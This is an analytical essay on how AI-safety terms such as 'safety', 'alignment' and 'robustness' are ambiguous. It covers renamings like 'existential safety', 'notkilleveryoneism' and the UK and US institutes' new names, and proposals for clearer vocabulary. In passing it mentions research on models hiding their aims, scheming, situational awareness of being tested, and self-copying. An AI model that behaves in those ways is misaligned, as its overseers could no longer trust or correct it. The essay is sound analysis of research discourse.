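Diplomats often choose vague words on purpose, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. In 1967, for example, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, whose English text called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". That text has no "the" before "territories", so some governments read it as not requiring withdrawal from all of them, while the French version suggested that full withdrawal was required. Governments have argued about the resolution's meaning ever since.

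The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a related practice, which he calls incompletely theorised agreement. People who disagree about principles can often agree on what to do. The 2023 statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" is an example. It specifies the harm but not the cause, so someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears rogue machines can both sign it without misunderstanding each other.

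For AI, this suggests that a broad word like "safety" can get governments to attend talks they would not attend if the topic were "takeover" or "censorship". They can then work out the details, as the scientists in Beijing did. If the organisers had insisted on a precise definition first, some might not have come.

Jha and colleagues argue that the several meanings of "AI alignment" hide disagreements about values behind what look like technical terms. A minister who hears that a model is "aligned" may not realise that somebody has chosen whose wishes count. The defence of constructive ambiguity doesn't apply to such a minister, because it relies on the parties knowing that the text is ambiguous, as diplomats usually do.

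Even deliberate ambiguity causes problems for the people who must apply the text. Lawmakers could agree that AI systems should be robust without deciding how many errors are acceptable in fog or under attack, but an engineer who writes a test for Article 15 needs a number. She may have to settle that question in a technical committee.

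## Proposed remedies and the record of past renamings

People who found one of these words misleading have tried to replace it, narrow it or define it. Nobody measured confusion before and after any of these attempts, so the evidence is what the people involved said and how others later used the words. This evidence is still useful for judging current proposals, because most of them resemble earlier attempts.

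### From "AI safety" to "AI existential safety"

In May 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, and David Krueger published a research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI and called its subject "existential safety". Critch gave his reasons in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Like Krueger, he thought that people who worried about extinction had chosen the label "AI safety" for tactical reasons. He called it a euphemism from a time when computer scientists rarely discussed bad outcomes of any kind. By 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", and he objected that keeping cars from crashing should count as safety.

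Critch also thought "safety" was the wrong concept, because it usually refers to acute harms, which happen at one place and time, like a crash. Humanity could also suffer a disaster that unfolds over many years, as AI systems with different owners interfere with each other, and the principles for getting many agents to live together are usually called ethics. He wanted "existential safety" to cover both kinds of harm.

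The new term was ambiguous from the start. In the same interview, the host took it to include building a thriving civilisation. Critch said he meant only preserving humanity's existence, although Nick Bostrom, who largely introduced "existential risk", had meant more by that phrase. *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), a blog post by a former colleague, gives a looser definition of his, which covers risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". Permanent machine rule over surviving humans might qualify under that definition but not the one in the interview.

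Krueger and some others still use the term, often shortened to "x-safety", and it prevents the misunderstanding about cars. But Krueger says "AI safety" has become shorthand for the same thing again, so most people seem to have gone back to the old term. The newer term's length may be part of the reason. In one Alignment Forum discussion, a participant complained that technical work on existential safety had no name that anyone could reasonably say aloud.

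### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Nate Soares of MIRI preferred "alignment" to "safety" because he found that people took "safety" to mean that a harmless but useless AI would be a success. In October 2022, he wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that "alignment" was itself sliding backwards on the "semantic treadmill", the process by which a replacement word picks up the problems of the word it replaced. He added that he might soon need another word.

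"AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name that Eliezer Yudkowsky promoted, looks like an attempt to end the cycle of renaming with a term that is hard to broaden. A company can describe a more polite chatbot as progress in safety or alignment, but hardly as progress in notkilleveryoneism. MIRI (2023) published a post in March about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The old word in brackets suggests that the writer expected some readers not to know the new one.

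The term had some use on forums, but one writer there called it unsuitable and noted that few people had adopted it. Others objected that it assumes a disputed prediction. Its bluntness makes it hard to dilute but limits who can use it, because someone who thinks a rogue AI would probably leave survivors can't honestly use it for their concern.

### "Intent alignment"

Paul Christiano kept the word "alignment" but narrowed it to systems that try to do what their operators want. In a later forum debate, one participant said this had caused much of the confusion, because people were already using "AI alignment" for the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well. Christiano had thought his usage was older than the page with the broad definition. He conceded the point when he found that the page was older, but maintained that MIRI had often used the narrow sense too. His critic wanted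 everyone to return to the broad definition and to say "AI x-safety" where readers might be confused.

Writers who use "intent alignment" can expect specialists to understand it, but "alignment" alone is as ambiguous as it was before the longer term was introduced. The post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* reports Twitter polls in which people split about evenly between defining it as AI that does what its maker or user intends and AI that is good. Followers of one account are a poor sample, but the result makes it unlikely that Christiano's definition had become standard.

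### Two government institutes drop "safety"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

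Reporters and campaigners interpreted the change differently. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*, is puzzling because the article describes the institute's original task as tackling security risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over a superintelligence. TechRadar, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, took "security" to mean protecting computers. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, emphasised defence and national security. Like "safety", "security" has several meanings, and the new name didn't make clear which one the government meant.

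Kyle (2025) set out the scope in a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks and matched what the public expected of it. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. The scope still included risks that come "from the models themselves", not only misuse by people. Under the definitions that Lin and colleagues propose, unintended harm from a model is a safety problem, so the new name describes that part of the work less well than the old one did.

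Officials had to adopt the new name, so its spread is weak evidence that people found it useful. The abbreviation, AISI, did not change, so people can use it without choosing between "safety" and "security". The most informative part of the announcement was the sentence excluding bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, and the government could have published that sentence under the old name.

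The American change followed in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre would seek voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate "demonstrable risks", compare American and foreign systems, and resist "burdensome" regulation abroad. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

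Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign of a deeper change in priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The centre's list of tasks could support either view, since it still includes testing for dangerous capabilities and now also includes promoting American interests. The new name avoids the ambiguity of "safety" by leaving out any reference to harm, so readers can't learn about this testing from the name alone.

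### Saying what is aligned with what

Jha and colleagues want authors who write "AI alignment" to identify the thing being aligned and the standard it should meet, which requires no new vocabulary. Instead of "we improve the alignment of a vision-language model", an abstract could say "we make the model's descriptions match photographs more closely, as judged by people who see both". The second version is longer, but it works even if nobody else follows the rule, and its meaning can't be diluted because it contains no contested term. Some ambiguities remain. For example, "the system aims at what its user wants" can still be read *de dicto* or *de re*.

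Jha and colleagues also recommend qualified terms for what researchers actually measure. People who worry about takeover have no superhuman system to study, so they experiment on current models. Jha and colleagues suggest calling the property studied in these experiments "Preference Alignment", meaning that the system has something like preferences and that those preferences are desirable by some standard. A sceptic could then question whether a model has preferences at all without arguing about takeover. Supporters could discuss whether fixing such preferences in current models brings them closer to preventing takeover.

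This proposal usefully separates a result from the reason for caring about it, but its example, "preference alignment", already has another meaning. Researchers who work on human feedback use the term for training a model to produce answers that people prefer, which does not require the model to have preferences of its own. A qualified term can therefore also have more than one meaning, as "cross-lingual alignment" now does, and authors would have to check whether a phrase is already in use before adopting it.

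Naming the goal of the research isn't enough either. Jha and colleagues discuss *gradual disempowerment*, the worry that people will slowly lose influence to AI. One researcher might train chatbots to contradict users who have fallen for a pseudoscientific theory, so that those users don't end up in a private bubble. Another might object that this gives AI companies too much power over what people believe, and train chatbots not to push back. Both would describe their work as preventing gradual disempowerment, though they are training chatbots to do opposite things.

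Their advice on talking to policymakers follows the same logic. A law that requires an "alignment audit" might produce a test of whether a model can copy itself when legislators were worried about racial bias, or a test for racial bias when they were worried about self-copying. Naming the property to be tested would prevent this, and an official could require the test without taking a side in the researchers' disputes.

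### Separate reviewers or mixed panels

Jha and colleagues also ask the main conferences to divide alignment into subareas, each with its own submission track and reviewers. The best argument for this is that a reviewer who understands bias audits may not be able to judge an experiment on whether models hide their aims. Reviewers are also less likely to apply the wrong meaning of "alignment" to papers from their own subarea.

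The tracks' labels would matter because authors choose their own track, and someone who misunderstands a label will send the paper to the wrong reviewers. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes a call for papers for a separate track on AI alignment, whose topics include modelling human preferences, supervising increasingly capable systems, and making systems work in "new or adversarial environments". Such a track separates alignment from the rest of AI but still groups together several meanings of "alignment" and two meanings of "robustness".

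Roytburg and Miller propose nearly the opposite. They complain that calls for papers already sort safety and ethics into different tracks, including the call from the conference on safe and ethical AI to which they addressed their paper. They want joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with mixed panels reviewing the results. They also want each field to borrow the other's methods. Interpretability tools from safety research could help auditors understand why a model is biased, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help determine which human values a system should follow.

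They also propose a benchmark that tests resistance to jailbreaks and fairness between groups at the same time. A developer might add a filter that blocks suspicious requests but also blocks harmless requests from people who write in a minority dialect. A jailbreak test would show only the improvement, and a fairness test run before the change would miss the harm, but the joint test would show both. Roytburg and Miller hope that such benchmarks will treat alignment as one property, which Jha and colleagues think is impossible. Developers can use a benchmark that reports two scores without settling that question.

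Jha and colleagues call the plans for unification premature, because a co-author network can't show whether the two groups' aims conflict. That is true, but the network is also weak support for their own proposal, because the study defined "safety" papers so broadly. Joint projects might be the quickest way to find out where the aims conflict.

Each plan could worsen the problem the other addresses. With separate pools, reviewers would see less of each other's work, and anyone submitting a paper that belongs to both fields would have to choose one. Mixed panels would include more reviewers from outside a paper's own tradition, some of whom would probably misread its terms.

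A conference could test whether specialist reviewers raise fewer objections that rest on another meaning of a word. It could send half of its alignment papers, chosen at random, to specialists and the other half to mixed panels, then have people who don't know which group wrote each review count those objections. It could also keep a single track and ask reviewers to describe their expertise in specific terms, such as "human feedback" or "hidden aims in models", which would bring most of the benefit of specialist reviewing without separating reviewers as much.

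### Dropping "alignment"

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" is the technical problem of building AI that does what its maker or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" is the problem of choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. The post compares using one word for both problems to having a single field for engine design and deciding where to drive.

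It also argues that without a word for the second problem, researchers drift towards the first, where they can improve a score and publish a paper, and leave the choice of goals to whoever wants to make it.

The two problems are hard to separate fully in practice. A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback decides whom to ask and what instructions to give them, so it chooses the goals and aims the system in the same step. "Aimability" is also close in meaning to "task reliability" and "intent alignment", and readers might commit the jangle fallacy by assuming that the three names refer to three different properties. One of the first comments on the post suggested another pair of terms, "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment. The kinds of alignment that Jha and colleagues list in 2026 range from "thick" to "decolonial" but don't include "aimability" or "goalcraft".

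The post *Dreams of AI alignment* explains that people keep using words they consider misleading because their friends use them and explaining a new term interrupts the conversation. Anyone who switches has to explain the new term right away but benefits only if many others switch too. A journal or conference could change this by requiring a term, but the forum writers who propose new words cannot require one.

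### Glossaries

Standards bodies have some power to fix what a term means, since contracts and regulations can refer to their definitions. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under *any* circumstances. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework instead uses "a *variety* of circumstances", wording taken from another ISO/IEC document.

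The two definitions can give different results for the linear classifier discussed earlier, which withstood random noise but not an attack. It is robust by NIST's wording if the circumstances are different kinds of noise. It isn't robust by the wording of ISO/IEC 22989, but no system is, since every system fails under some circumstances. NIST's wording is too lenient, because almost any system will pass if the tester chooses the circumstances. A consistently bad model can also count as robust under both definitions.

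A glossary could fix this by requiring anyone who claims robustness to state the disturbances, their size, and whether the score is an average or a worst case. Such a rule would help buyers of medical devices, because a contract could make it binding. Academic authors don't have to consult a standard, and it can't clear up their disputes if they never read it.

### Differences in how the two communities think

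Richard Ngo's 2026 post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* describes a problem that definitions would not solve. An *ontology*, as he uses the word, is the set of concepts that a group uses to think about its subject. Developers in mainstream machine learning used to set a system's goal by writing a reward function. Researchers who thought this way saw little sense in setting an AI's goal with an instruction in ordinary language. They also saw little sense in the idea of *situational awareness*, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

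Ngo says that explaining such concepts to mainstream researchers was slow and unrewarding. They raised objections that seemed like nitpicking to the alignment community, and those who accepted a concept in principle often didn't change their other views to fit. He attributes this partly to the difference in concepts and partly to motivated reasoning, since accepting the consequences would have affected their careers. Now that language models clearly follow instructions, mainstream researchers use the new terms, but he thinks many of them would give confused answers if asked why models follow instructions.

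Ngo thinks that translating a term to reduce one confusion can also introduce another, which could mislead even the translators. His example is "goal misgeneralization", the name that Langosco and colleagues adopted to prevent confusion. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, so it makes sense to call running past it the wrong way to generalise. But if an AI meets a situation that its designers never considered, there may be no correct way to generalise from its training. Ngo thinks this is the real problem, and that the name hides it by implying that a correct answer exists.

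Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the work on emergent misalignment, studies what he calls "out-of-context reasoning", and Ngo allows that translating this idea into machine learning terms may have helped Evans do interesting experiments. Ngo also credits mainstream researchers with pushing the alignment community to be more precise. He still advises paying less attention to their concepts and developing new ones until they can replace the old.

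If Ngo is right, shared vocabulary would not end the disagreement and could hide it, since both sides would use "situational awareness" while only one had thought through what it implies. However, this is one participant's recollection, and his opponents would dispute his explanation of their motives. Ngo also calls several of the alignment community's own terms vague or confused, including "scheming" and "alignment research". One commenter replied that researchers can make progress on a concept like scheming without first settling what "alignment" means.

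Jha and colleagues give a simpler reason to expect disagreement to continue even if the terms change. They point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. That is a dispute about facts, which new terms would not settle. Clearer terms would at least help researchers see what they disagree about.
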